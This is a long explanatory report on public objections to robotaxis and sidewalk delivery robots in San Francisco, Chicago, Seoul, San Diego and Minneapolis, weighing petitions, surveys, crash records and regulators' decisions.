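A Safe Street Rebel member told Disconnect that most San Franciscans disliked the cars, but cited no poll. Waymo said more than 100,000 people were on its waiting list. The list shows that many residents wanted the service, but it doesn't show what most of them thought, since someone can want a ride and still resent being stuck behind a robotaxi. Some disability advocates urged the commission to approve Waymo's permit because the cars would give disabled people more independence, while others worried about wheelchair access and whether the cars would recognize disabled pedestrians.

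Just over a week after the vote, a Cruise car and a fire truck collided, injuring a passenger. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues a separate permit that robotaxi companies need, asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet. An article republished by Kevin Mullin's office (2023) describes a letter about the permits from Mullin and Nancy Pelosi, who both represented the area in Congress. They expected driverless cars to save many lives one day, but said no state or federal agency had the data to evaluate the cars' overall safety.

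### The crash of October 2

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing at Fifth and Market streets, then drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She suffered severe injuries. Cruise later explained that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

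Cruise met with the DMV the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the company showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not tell them that it had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permit on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. It also suspended Cruise's driverless testing but still allowed tests with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

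Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, gave a somewhat milder account. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, the firm found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that transmission problems kept some of them from seeing the end and Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging. The firm said the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), and that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

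Even the law firm's report found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on making sure reporters knew their car had not caused the initial collision, and that they did not correct the public account after they learned about the dragging, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Later in 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge. It admitted giving the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, a false report to influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding on intent.

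### What people wrote to the commission

The cone group was small and disliked cars in general. The public comments that Nordhoff analyzed contain a broader set of complaints. The 2023 version of the study covers 325 comments (2,283 sentences) that people sent to the commission about the permits between February 2020 and August 2023. Most commenters seemed to have encountered robotaxis as bystanders, and only a few said they had ridden in one.

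Nordhoff made a list of keywords for each theme and had a program count every sentence that contained at least two keywords from the same list. The two most common themes, with 76 sentences each, were the lack of eye contact or gestures from a driver and conflicts such as near misses. Traffic problems had 52 sentences, poor access for disabled people 51, privacy 42, and the public's lack of a say 25. Illegal driving and lack of transparency had none.

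The zeros for illegal driving and transparency are clearly wrong, because the paper quotes comments on both. "I encountered a Cruise car that ran a stop sign" contains none of the keywords for illegal driving. Another commenter objected that it is illegal for cars to park in a bus stop, but that comment contains only one keyword, "illegal", and the program required two. "The lack of transparency is alarming" also contains only one keyword. Nordhoff acknowledges that the two-keyword rule explains some of the low counts.

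The rule can also inflate a count. "Pedestrian" and "crosswalk" are both keywords for missing eye contact, so the program could count a complaint that the cars fail to yield to pedestrians in crosswalks under that concern, although the complaint is about breaking the law. The program also undercounted praise. It found only one sentence about the cars making streets safer, while the paper quotes eight commenters who said so, including several cyclists who felt safer around robotaxis than around human drivers.

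For the published version, Nordhoff (2024), in *Resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, worked with 328 comments and counted the themes by hand, after using ChatGPT to help identify them. The results for themes that appear in both versions are very different:

| Complaint | Sentences, by keyword (2023) | Mentions, by hand (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses and other conflicts | 76 | 24 |
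| No eye contact or gestures | 76 | 14 |
| Poor access for disabled people | 51 | 32 |
| Privacy | 42 | 31 |
| Unpredictable driving | 26 | 16 |
| Lost jobs | 19 | 25 |
| Liability and accountability | 16 | 46 |
| Illegal driving | 0 | 13 |
| Threat to humanity | 0 | 4 |

Nordhoff also redrew some of the categories, so not every difference is an error in the first count. But the hand count changes which complaints seem to matter most. The largest category, with 96 mentions, is unfair decision-making, which covers the lack of consent, the companies' failure to share data and the suspicion that officials favored the industry. Blocking traffic, with 78 mentions, is by far the most common complaint about the cars' behavior on the street.

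The comments are a good source for what people objected to, but neither version can show how many San Franciscans held these views. People chose whether to comment and could read earlier comments first, and activists urged them to pressure the commission. The 2024 version also leaves out comments about the cars' benefits, because Nordhoff wanted to explain resistance.

### Which complaints held up

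The protesters were right that driverless cars blocked emergency vehicles and buses. The commission accepted that the cars had interfered with firefighters and transit even as it approved the permits, and the city received more reports about Waymo's cars after the vote. Driverless cars also blocked garbage trucks, with a union representative counting as many as 55 cases in 2023, according to the Transportation Trades Department's *Sample of Incidents Involving Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2023). The union has an interest in protecting drivers' jobs, but its complaint matches the fire department's.

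How often this happened is less certain. The activist told Disconnect that the cars blocked buses "basically every night". Taylor cites 12 reported incidents involving the city's transit system between September 2022 and March 2023, and adds that the real number could be much higher. The activist was probably exaggerating, but nobody had the records to show by how much.

The records support the protesters' complaints about erratic stops, but they are too incomplete to give a rate per mile. The city logged almost 600 street incidents involving driverless cars from June 2022 to June 2023, including unexpected stops, erratic driving and traffic violations, but the log covered only what people happened to report. Waymo's count of 58 retrievals leaves out every car that the company got moving again without sending someone. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist quoted by KQED, had found in open-source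 driving software that very cautious programming can make a car stop or swerve when it would be safe to continue. Wan did not study Cruise's or Waymo's software, but the finding makes the complaints more plausible.

The complaint that driverless cars escaped accountability was partly right. Commenters wrote that nobody could cite the cars for traffic violations. The city agreed that it lacked the tools to enforce the traffic code against them, though it could give them parking tickets. One commenter went further, writing that if a driverless car hit someone, nobody could hold the company accountable. Cruise's suspension and fine contradict this, but those penalties came only after a severe injury and a false report. Nothing comparable followed from the hundreds of smaller incidents in the city's log.

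The complaint that the companies withheld data was borne out. Before the vote, they did not have to keep track of most stops that blocked buses or fire engines. The commission added a rule on stoppages in 2024. The companies did not tell the city how many cars they had on the road until the August 7 meeting, although it had asked repeatedly. Cruise then failed to tell the DMV about the dragging. On the blog Safe Autonomy, Koopman compared the state and federal crash databases for July and August 2023 and found that 31 Cruise crashes in the federal one were missing from California's. Different reporting rules may explain some of these, so the gap alone doesn't prove concealment.

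The protesters' claim that robotaxis endanger pedestrians was partly borne out for Cruise, but later evidence contradicts it as a claim about all robotaxis. Many commenters described near misses in crosswalks, and an activist told VICE that the cars had started to inch forward to bully people out of the way. Nobody has checked most of these accounts. The October crash confirmed that a Cruise car could badly hurt a pedestrian through a mistake that few human drivers would make. But a human driver hit the woman first, and one crash can't establish that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo's later crash record suggests that its cars are less dangerous.

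**Safe Street Rebel's prediction that robotaxis would increase traffic and weaken public transit could not be tested in 2023**, because the city had only a few hundred of them. The group expected robotaxis to follow Uber and Lyft, which had promised to reduce congestion but, in the group's view, had made it worse.

The activists' best-supported claims described problems that the fire chief was also reporting to the commission in person. So for emergency vehicles, the third premise of the misalignment argument, that formal metrics don't already record the harm, is only partly true. Crash statistics didn't include the harm, but the commission knew about it and applied rules under which it did not count. The protests drew wide attention to the problem, with 4.6 million views for one post, but the commission learned little from them that it hadn't heard from firefighters.

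### One protest, two companies

Activists put cones on both Cruise's and Waymo's cars and demanded the same limits on both companies, which is the strongest objection to treating the protests as a reliable warning. Cruise lost its permits within three months and never recovered. On December 10, 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. Waymo was expanding into more cities at the time, as Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* notes.

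The companies' fates are an imperfect measure of how well their cars drove. GM said it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis because of the time and money needed to scale up the business. Cruise also had bad luck, because its worst crash began with a human driver's hit-and-run, and nobody knows what a Waymo would have done in the same position. A company can also grow while the complaints about it remain true. Waymo's cars were still blocking buses in July 2026, and one recall listed by the AI Incident Database covered 3,871 of its driving systems. But the DMV found Cruise's cars unsafe and Cruise admitted to a false report, so the companies did differ in ways the protest missed.

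A person on the street can see a stopped car but not the software error that stopped it or what the company later tells regulators. Some of the relevant evidence was inside Cruise, where the protesters could not see it in July 2023. The Transportation Trades Department cites a November 2023 report by *The Intercept*, based on internal documents, that Cruise knew its cars had trouble recognizing children in some situations.

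Even a careful count of stalled cars could have misled the activists. At night Cruise ran about 300 cars in San Francisco, while Waymo usually had about 100 on the road at any time. If every car were equally likely to stall, three of every four robotaxis that stalled at night would have been Cruise's. A tally by company would have made Cruise look three times worse only because it had three times as many cars. To compare the companies, the activists would have needed each one's incidents and miles, the kind of data they complained about not having.

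The crash also differed from the failures the protests were mostly about. Activists and city officials had spent months complaining about cars that stopped and wouldn't move, but the Cruise car did its worst damage when it tried to pull over after stopping. Had it stayed where it was, it would have blocked the lane like other stalled robotaxis, but the woman's injuries might have been less severe. Someone who had warned in general that the cars couldn't handle unusual situations can fairly claim to have been right, but getting the cars to stop blocking the road would not have prevented this crash and might have made it more likely.

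The protesters could detect problems that Cruise and Waymo shared. Both companies' cars could stop in a lane and stay there until remote staff or a technician resolved the problem. Both companies could expand without meeting any standard for how often this happened, and neither had to tell the city when it did. It was reasonable to treat the companies alike on these points, and the people who had to work around the cars were well placed to notice them.

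If the commission had taken the protest as a reason to ban robotaxis in August 2023, it would have stopped Cruise before the October crash, but also Waymo, whose cars turned out to have a good crash record. The city asked only that the commission collect more data and let each company grow in steps as its performance allowed. That would have made sense even without knowing which company was worse, and it might have helped the commission find out.

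The DMV had already distinguished between the companies before October, when, in response to a crash by a Cruise car, it asked only Cruise to halve its fleet. The city continued to address the industry as a whole. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), issued on the day of the suspension, the San Francisco City Attorney welcomed the decision and repeated the city's request to reverse the expansion of driverless cars in general. Residents can now report robotaxi incidents to the City of San Francisco through an online form that asks for the car's company.

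## Why do residents object to delivery robots on sidewalks?

Delivery robots are much slower and lighter than robotaxis, and people who object to them mostly complain that they get in the way. When Josh Robertson, who lives on Chicago's North Side, asked residents to describe their encounters with the robots, they most often described obstruction, such as a robot stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. Sidewalks have no lanes, so people settle who goes first with a glance or a small step to the side. If a robot can't do the same, pedestrians have to work around it.

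### Chicago's experiment

Chicago's City Council approved a pilot program for delivery robots in 2022. The city's business department licenses the companies and runs the program with the city's transportation department. Coco Robotics began delivering in and around the West Loop in December 2024. A second company, Serve Robotics, followed on September 30, 2025, in 14 neighborhoods. By May 2026 the two had about 100 robots in the city, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026). A person always monitors each Coco robot remotely, while Serve's robots mostly drive themselves and staff step in when necessary, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026).

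Both companies hold "emerging business" permits, which let a company try out a business that the city's existing licenses don't cover. City code reserves these permits for activities with "potential risks to the public health, safety and welfare". They last two years and normally can't be renewed, but in May 2025 a council committee took up a proposal to give Coco two more years and let its robots carry advertising (McDevitt, 2025, *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit*). A city spokesperson said the extra time would help test the viability of Coco's business. The city had set up the pilot to test whether robots could replace car trips without inconveniencing other people on the sidewalk, and a delivery business can be viable even if its robots get in pedestrians' way.

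### The petition and its numbers

Robertson liked the robots at first. "I'm a Star Wars fan," he told CBS News. He changed his mind on a walk with his family, when a robot with bright headlights came toward them and they instinctively got out of its way.

His petition asks the city to pause the program until the two departments publish what they know about the robots' safety and their compliance with the Americans with Disabilities Act, the federal law that requires cities to keep sidewalks accessible. The departments would also have to hold a public hearing on those findings and on the effect on local jobs, and then write clear rules. Taken literally, the petition asks for evidence, and a good safety record could satisfy it. But its headline is *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (No Sidewalk Bots, 2025), and anyone who signed because of that headline probably wants the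 robots gone regardless of the data.

The organizers hoped for 250 signatures. By December 8, 2025, they had more than 2,350, along with over 350 incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). By March, they had about 3,700 signatures. The companies reported far fewer safety incidents in Chicago in 2025, "just a handful" over nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk, according to a *Chicago Tribune* story republished as Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*.

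If each of the 350 reports described a separate incident during those miles, the robots caused one incident every 86 miles. If "a handful" means five, the companies' figure is one every 6,000 miles. Neither number is a good estimate of how often the robots cause trouble. Some people used the petition's incident field to express worries about surveillance, so the organizers' total includes entries that describe no incident. The companies' permits require them to report injuries, so their figure probably leaves out most obstructions, such as a robot making a man with a walker wait for a minute.

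The city can work out the real rate better than either side, because both departments review monthly reports from the companies, and in December 2025 the city added a category for robot complaints to 311, its non-emergency line. So the petition's demand to publish the findings is reasonable even if the robots turn out to be quite safe.

Complaints also varied by neighborhood. Alderman Bill Conway, whose ward was one of the first to get the robots, told Axios that his office had received only "a handful of questions" since they arrived. Residents there may not have minded the robots, or may not have thought to call an alderman about them.

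Residents also object to the robots on privacy grounds, which better driving would not address. Each Coco robot has five cameras that record constantly, and the company uses the footage to develop self-driving software. In October 2026, two class-action lawsuits accused Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve of biometric privacy violations*.

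### Injuries, broken glass and the companies' replies

Anthony Jonas turned a corner near his apartment and stumbled over a robot. His eyelid hit the flag that makes the robot easier to see, and he needed stitches. The *Tribune* describes a similar accident, possibly the same one, in which a 33-year-old man tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus. A Serve representative said the man "simply walked away" with no visible marks, but the company later processed a claim for him. Another resident, Caity Collins, said a robot "rammed straight into the back of my leg" (Jordan, 2025, *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*). Her account is harder to check, though the robot's cameras may have recorded what happened.

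In the best-documented failures, robots broke glass but hurt nobody. On March 22, 2026, a Serve robot drove through the side panel of a bus shelter, and two days later a Coco robot shattered another one. The crashes looked alike on video but had different causes. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three sensors on its robot had failed at once. Human supervision might have prevented that crash, but it helped cause Coco's. Coco said dull light had made the glass hard for its robot to detect, and a remote operator had then chosen to steer through the shelter to get around a post.

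Coco called its crash the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. Most of those miles must have been in other cities, since the two companies together logged fewer than 30,000 miles in Chicago in 2025. That makes the record weak evidence of how well the robots avoid Chicago's bus shelters in March. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that winter dirt and snow make glass easier for a robot to detect, and that rain can wash them off.

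Afterward, Serve slowed its robots near bus shelters, and Coco told its operators never to drive through one. Serve also put an advertisement on the repaired shelter, written as an apology from the robot for taking "breaking into the market" too literally. Robertson, however, said he was thankful that nobody had been on the other side of the glass.

In early September, a group of Coco robots blocked a sidewalk as they left their station for the day. The company said a deployment error had made them all reroute at once, and that it had fixed the routing and added safeguards, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). Software can prevent this kind of pileup, but it can do much less about robots that crowd the sidewalk while waiting where they are supposed to be. Ethan Venzon told Jordan that several robots at a time sometimes wait outside a restaurant and take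 up much of the sidewalk.

Direct action against the robots seems to have been rare. City records for 2025 mention a Coco robot "recovered" from a canal and three Serve robots "flipped", two of them while standing still. Some Chicagoans have freed robots stuck in the snow.

### What the 1st Ward survey can tell us

In early 2026, Coco and Serve wanted to expand across Chicago's 1st Ward, which includes parts of Wicker Park and Logan Square. Alderman Daniel La Spata held a community meeting with both companies, where residents asked about accessibility, data collection and pedestrian safety. His office then circulated an online survey, according to Futurism's *You've Been Served*. Almost 500 residents replied, according to Block Club Chicago's *Why Many Chicagoans Are Saying No To More Delivery Robots*, and 83.7% strongly disagreed with letting the robots expand. La Spata called the result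 "unequivocal" in *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (2026). He let Coco keep its small existing area but said neither company would expand further into the ward.

The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent residents as a whole, though 500 people would be plenty for a random sample. They had to hear about the survey, probably through the alderman's office, a neighbor or the press, and then care enough to answer it. Someone who had just tripped over a robot had more reason to reply than someone who had never thought about the robots.

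If residents who strongly opposed expansion were five times as likely to respond to the survey as everyone else, a ward in which only half the residents strongly opposed it would produce a result of about 83%. Nobody knows the real ratio. The survey shows that around 400 residents strongly opposed expansion, which an alderman has good reason to take seriously, but it can't show what most of the ward thought.

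It also asked about expansion, not how the robots behaved, so a resident could vote no because of jobs, cameras or a general dislike of the idea. La Spata accepted that deliveries cause congestion, but wanted solutions that don't create "an additional litany of issues".

### A robot on a curb ramp

The disability objection is the most serious because it concerns people who can't step around a robot. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy street by the campus. A Starship Technologies delivery robot was standing on the curb ramp at the far side. By her account, she was stuck in the road as the light was changing, and escaped by driving her chair up the curb next to the ramp, where it could have gotten stuck halfway. The university paused the robot trial after she described the incident publicly.

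The robot didn't need to malfunction for this to happen. A cautious and apparently sensible rule is enough:

1. A robot that wants to cross a street should wait on the sidewalk until the crossing is safe.
2. The robot has small wheels, so it uses the curb ramp to get down to the road, and the ramp is a natural place to wait.
3. A wheelchair user coming the other way enters the crosswalk while she has the signal. She needs the same ramp to get out of the road.
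4. When she arrives, the robot detects an obstacle in front of it. A robot that stops for obstacles stays where it is.
5. The signal changes, and she is still in the road.

A robot waiting on a curb ramp can block a wheelchair user's only way out of the street, while a pedestrian who can walk can step over the curb beside it and may barely notice the robot. The robot's rules for waiting and stopping each reduce the risk of a collision, but together they can keep the wheelchair user in the path of traffic.

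An ordinary safety record would show nothing wrong in this case, because the robot hit nobody and stayed out of the road. Time limits on idling wouldn't catch the problem either, since the robot may have stood there for less than a minute. The Los Angeles transportation department (LADOT), in its *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021), defines a robot that sits idle for up to an hour as "dwelling" and one that sits for longer as "parking". That distinction may help with robots abandoned on a sidewalk, but even ten seconds can be too long for a robot to stand on a curb ramp.

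This is a clear example of misalignment in the wider sense, since almost anyone would agree that a person in a wheelchair has good reason to object to being stuck in traffic. It is also fairly easy to fix, because a robot can wait beside the ramp, enter it only when nobody is approaching from the road, and back away if someone appears. Engineers who had tested the robot with wheelchair users would probably have found the problem before Ackerman did.

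We can't tell from a single case how often this happens. In Chicago, Robertson says that people who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches have reported problems, but he gives no separate count. Publishing the city's disability-access findings could help settle the question.

### Who makes way for whom

Most encounters are much milder than Ackerman's. Someone sees a robot coming, steps aside and walks on. Nobody reports these encounters, so the best evidence comes from researchers who follow the robots.

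*Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) describes walks alongside delivery robots in two districts of Seoul, over a week in each. People consistently gave way, and the robots rarely moved to avoid them. Instead, the robots sounded a car horn or played a recording of a polite female voice, the source of the paper's title. They had been running in both districts for more than a year, so novelty is unlikely to explain the pattern.

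People responded to the robots differently in the two districts. One is a crowded business center that about 650,000 people pass through each day. Most of them walked fast and looked straight ahead, often while on the phone. The robots were only about knee-high, so people noticed them late, and there were many near-collisions and last-moment dodges. The other district is a newer area on the outskirts, where office workers and residents walked more slowly and often stopped to watch. Some opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants.

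The same robot can therefore cause much more trouble on one street than on another. A company's tests on a quiet street may not predict well how its robots will affect people downtown, and averaging results from both places would hide the difference.

*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) calls the pattern "robot privilege". It draws on more than 120 hours of fieldwork in two Seoul districts and on interviews with business staff, robot operators and over 30 people who regularly shared space with the robots. It adds detail to the other paper but doesn't independently confirm it, because both come from the same researchers and the same kind of setting. Neither paper gives a rate, such as the number of people who step aside per mile, and the first describes its findings as partial.

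Hidden staff also made the robots look more independent than they were. Field operators in casual clothes followed the robots, adjusted their speed and routes, and hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their food. Anyone who judged the technology by how smoothly the deliveries went would have credited the robots with work that these operators and the pedestrians did.

### What a smooth trip leaves out

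Suppose a robot travels a quarter of a mile in five minutes without hitting anyone, stopping or needing remote help. By those measures, the trip is perfect whether the sidewalk was empty or 20 people had to step out of the way. A robot that stopped for three seconds for each of those 20 people would take a minute longer and score worse.

A developer who improves a robot by rewarding fast trips without collisions could unintentionally end up with one that relies on people to get out of its way. This can happen if the score leaves out the effort pedestrians make to avoid the robot.

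Researchers could roughly measure that effort by comparing how often people move around a robot with how often a robot moves around people. For Mineta Transportation Institute's *Robots Among Us* (2022), students watched delivery robots in San José for 12 hours and counted the times a robot moved around people. They also recorded close calls and reactions such as deliberately blocking the robot.

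Such a count would still need interpreting. Pedestrians make way for strollers and hand trucks all day, and most don't resent it. Stepping aside takes a healthy adult about a second, so even thousands of these moments may add up to little harm. But the same step can be difficult or impossible for someone with a walker or a guide dog. Neither the count nor an average would show this difference, so a useful measure would also record who had to move and whether they could.

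### The case for the robots

The companies' main argument is that the robots replace cars. Serve told Axios that cars handle about 90% of last-mile deliveries, the final leg from restaurant or store to customer. Alex Nelson, who manages its Chicago fleet, asked opponents whether they would accept the same burrito arriving by car or truck. The question is fair because sidewalk robots are mostly a nuisance to pedestrians, not a lethal danger as cars are.

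The number of car trips the robots replace is less clear. Kashani said every robot trip means one less car trip, which can't be right if, by Serve's own figure, about 10% of deliveries don't use a car. Robots may replace a car trip in less than 90% of their deliveries, since Serve's deliver no farther than a mile and a half, a distance that suits a bicycle. Without the robots, some customers would have walked to the restaurant or not ordered at all. The city could estimate the effect by comparing car deliveries in similar neighborhoods with and without robots.

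The robots' low speed is a stronger argument for their safety. Both companies told CBS News that their robots cannot exceed 5 miles per hour and slow down near pedestrians. Serve says that a robot has 1/3,000th of the kinetic energy of a car. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car has 36 times as much at 30 miles per hour as at 5. A robot moving at 5 miles per hour would have to weigh about 48 pounds to have 1/3,000th of the energy of a two-ton car at 30. The exact ratio depends on the weights and speeds that Serve assumed, but a robot is clearly much less likely than a car to kill someone.

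This argument is about how bad a collision would be, but most Chicago complaints are about obstruction. Kyle Lucas of Better Streets Chicago, a pedestrian advocacy group, also objected that the city had no vehicles "roaming around on our sidewalks" before the robots came. Fewer cars would make the road safer, while the robots inconvenience people on the sidewalk. Many people use both and might gain overall, but someone who rarely crosses a busy road and needs a clear sidewalk could lose.

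Restaurants may benefit from another way to deliver food. When Coco launched in Chicago, its co-founder Zach Rash said the robots would complement human drivers, according to Axios' *Coco the food delivery robot is now in Chicago* (2024). The businesses in Seoul had a more mixed experience. Staff had to carry orders outside, load the robots and watch a separate app, and a large order could need several robots. "Delivery riders just come in and grab the order," one café owner told Cheon and Shin. Chicago's restaurants may use a better system, but a lower delivery fee could still come with more work for staff.

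### Limits, bans and Chicago's deadline

San Francisco adopted much tighter rules in December 2017. It restricted delivery robots to testing, capped them at three per company and nine citywide, and required a person to stay within 30 feet of each one. That person could have moved a robot off a curb ramp. But paying someone to accompany every robot removes most of the savings, so the rules made an ordinary delivery service impractical.

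Toronto went further in 2021 and banned the robots from sidewalks and bike lanes. A ban reliably protects people who need a clear sidewalk, but the city gives up any reduction in car trips and any chance to learn whether residents would accept better-behaved robots.

More recently, Glendale's council split 3 to 2 over a moratorium, and a proposal in Philadelphia would charge $1,000 per delivery. A moratorium can buy time to write rules, which is similar to what Robertson petitioned for. The Philadelphia charge would work as a ban, because almost nobody would pay it to have dinner delivered. A charge of a dollar or two could instead pay for inspections and curb repairs, and it would give companies a reason to drop trips of little value. But a flat charge would be the same for a robot that blocks a ramp as for one that waits beside it, so it wouldn't encourage better behavior.

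Chicago has kept its pilot going. After the bus shelter crashes, Mayor Brandon Johnson said the program was "serving its purpose" by showing the city what works and what needs to improve. In August 2026, Serve announced a partnership with the delivery app Grubhub that covers Chicago, according to Fast Casual's *Wonder, Serve Robotics partner to expand autonomous delivery on Grubhub* (2026). In early December, Serve expanded to three South Side neighborhoods with more than 48,000 residents, as CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reports. La Spata's refusal kept the companies from spreading across one ward, but they continued to grow elsewhere.

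The program ends after May 2027 unless the City Council votes to continue it. This gives opponents an advantage that San Francisco's cone protesters never had.

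## Can a city refuse robotaxis?

San Diego's City Council cannot end robotaxi service the way Chicago's can end its delivery-robot program, by letting it expire. On September 14, 2026, a month after California approved Waymo's paid service in San Diego, the council voted unanimously to urge the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). The resolution did not affect robotaxi service because it only requested local control (Giraudet, *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

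### Who decides in the United States

A city can refuse robotaxis only if state and federal law leave it the power to do so. The federal government regulates the vehicle through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets standards for design and equipment and can force a company to recall a defective model. States regulate driving. They license drivers, write traffic law and decide whether a car may operate without a driver. They also decide what powers their cities have. Lawyers call it preemption when state or federal law prevents a city from regulating a matter itself.

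In California, two state agencies, the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decide whether robotaxis may operate, and neither needs the city's agreement. The DMV allows a driverless car on public roads if it is satisfied that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The CPUC then decides whether the company may charge passengers. Because the DMV handles road safety, the CPUC mostly reviews a passenger safety plan, which includes how riders find the right car and contact the company during a trip.

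The commission chose this arrangement deliberately. San Francisco had asked it to limit driverless cars to pilot tests run jointly with local authorities. The commission refused in 2020, saying this limit would create a "patchwork of local regulations" and give cities "veto power" over the service. Waymo (2026) quoted both phrases when it answered San Diego's objections.

Cities and other local bodies keep some smaller powers. A city can write parking tickets, and an airport can usually control who picks up passengers at its terminals. In November 2025, San Diego's taxi advisory committee recommended banning driverless cars at the airport, filing formal protests, and asking the state to give communities a vote, according to OB Rag's *Roadblocks Mount to Waymo Coming to San Diego* (2025).

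### San Diego's protest

The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System (MTS) runs the city's buses and trolleys and also regulates its taxis. Its board voted almost unanimously in January 2026 to oppose Waymo's expansion without local oversight, according to the blog post *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026). MTS then protested to the commission that Waymo's cars could stall and block buses or trolley tracks, citing the December 2025 blackout in San Francisco as an example. It also argued that the cars would take business from taxis, and that cities and counties should have a say in whether the service came at all.

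Commission staff dismissed all three without deciding whether any was true. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that an expansion like this needs only a technical check that the company has followed existing rules. People can protest that the application contains errors or breaks the law, for instance, but not that the policy behind it is bad. Staff wrote that safe driving was the DMV's responsibility, and that competition with taxis and local control belonged in a separate proceeding on general policy. They approved the expansion on August 14. It allows Waymo to offer rides in 18 counties, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026).

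Timing also hurt MTS. The DMV, which is responsible for safe driving, had approved Waymo's larger territory on November 21, 2025, about two months before the transit board voted. MTS raised its concern about blocked tracks after that approval, and the agency taking protests said the concern was outside its authority.

The warning came true at least once, three months after the approval. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) mentions a video of a Waymo stuck on San Diego's trolley tracks. One incident doesn't establish how often this will happen, and human drivers get stuck there too. But the people who run the trolleys had raised a specific objection, and the commission never answered it on its merits.

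San Diego's experience was typical. Commission staff have approved each of Waymo's last three expansions:

| Expansion | Protests | Supportive responses |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula, 2024 | 5 | 81 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula, 2025 | 0 | 23 |
| San Diego, Sacramento and other areas, 2026 | 2 | 29 |

Four local government bodies and a taxi drivers' group filed the 2024 protests (CPUC, 2024). CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150* upheld the staff's finding that none of them had valid grounds. The following year, nobody protested the San José expansion (CPUC, 2025). The number of formal protests is a poor measure of how many local governments object. The lower numbers since 2024 may reflect growing acceptance, but local officials had also learned that these protests fail, so some may have stopped filing them.

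The commission does consider policy arguments in its separate proceeding, where the SFMTA filed comments in February 2026. Cities can try to persuade the commission there, but the commission still makes the decision.

State regulators can act quickly. The DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in California starting November 11, 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymos had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo pointed out that the construction incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

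San Diego's transportation officials renewed their call for local control after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). The ban fits their case poorly because the state restricted the cars before anyone was hurt. The trolley incident supports it better, because a city has more reason than a state agency to care about one station.

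### Minneapolis and the human monitor

Minnesota has no law on driverless cars, so Minneapolis could try to do what San Diego could only ask for. A state task force recommended in 2025 that Minnesota allow the cars under new rules. Legislators drafted regulations but passed none.

Four members of the Minneapolis City Council then proposed an ordinance that would require every autonomous car to carry a licensed driver as a "safety monitor", with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* that the monitors would earn at least the minimum wage. Companies would need a city license. The rules would take effect in October 2027, leaving time to adjust them.

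Supporters argued for the ordinance on safety and jobs. They warned of blocked traffic and transit, which San Francisco had seen during its blackout. Council member Robin Wonsley said the city needed "something in place" while it worked out fuller rules. Uber and Lyft driver Said Mohamed, who helps organize other drivers, said a company coming in to take their jobs "is not something normal". Council member Jamal Osman said drivers spend their earnings in Minneapolis, while money paid to Waymo goes "back to Silicon Valley". Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban" and said its service would help people who can't drive, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026).

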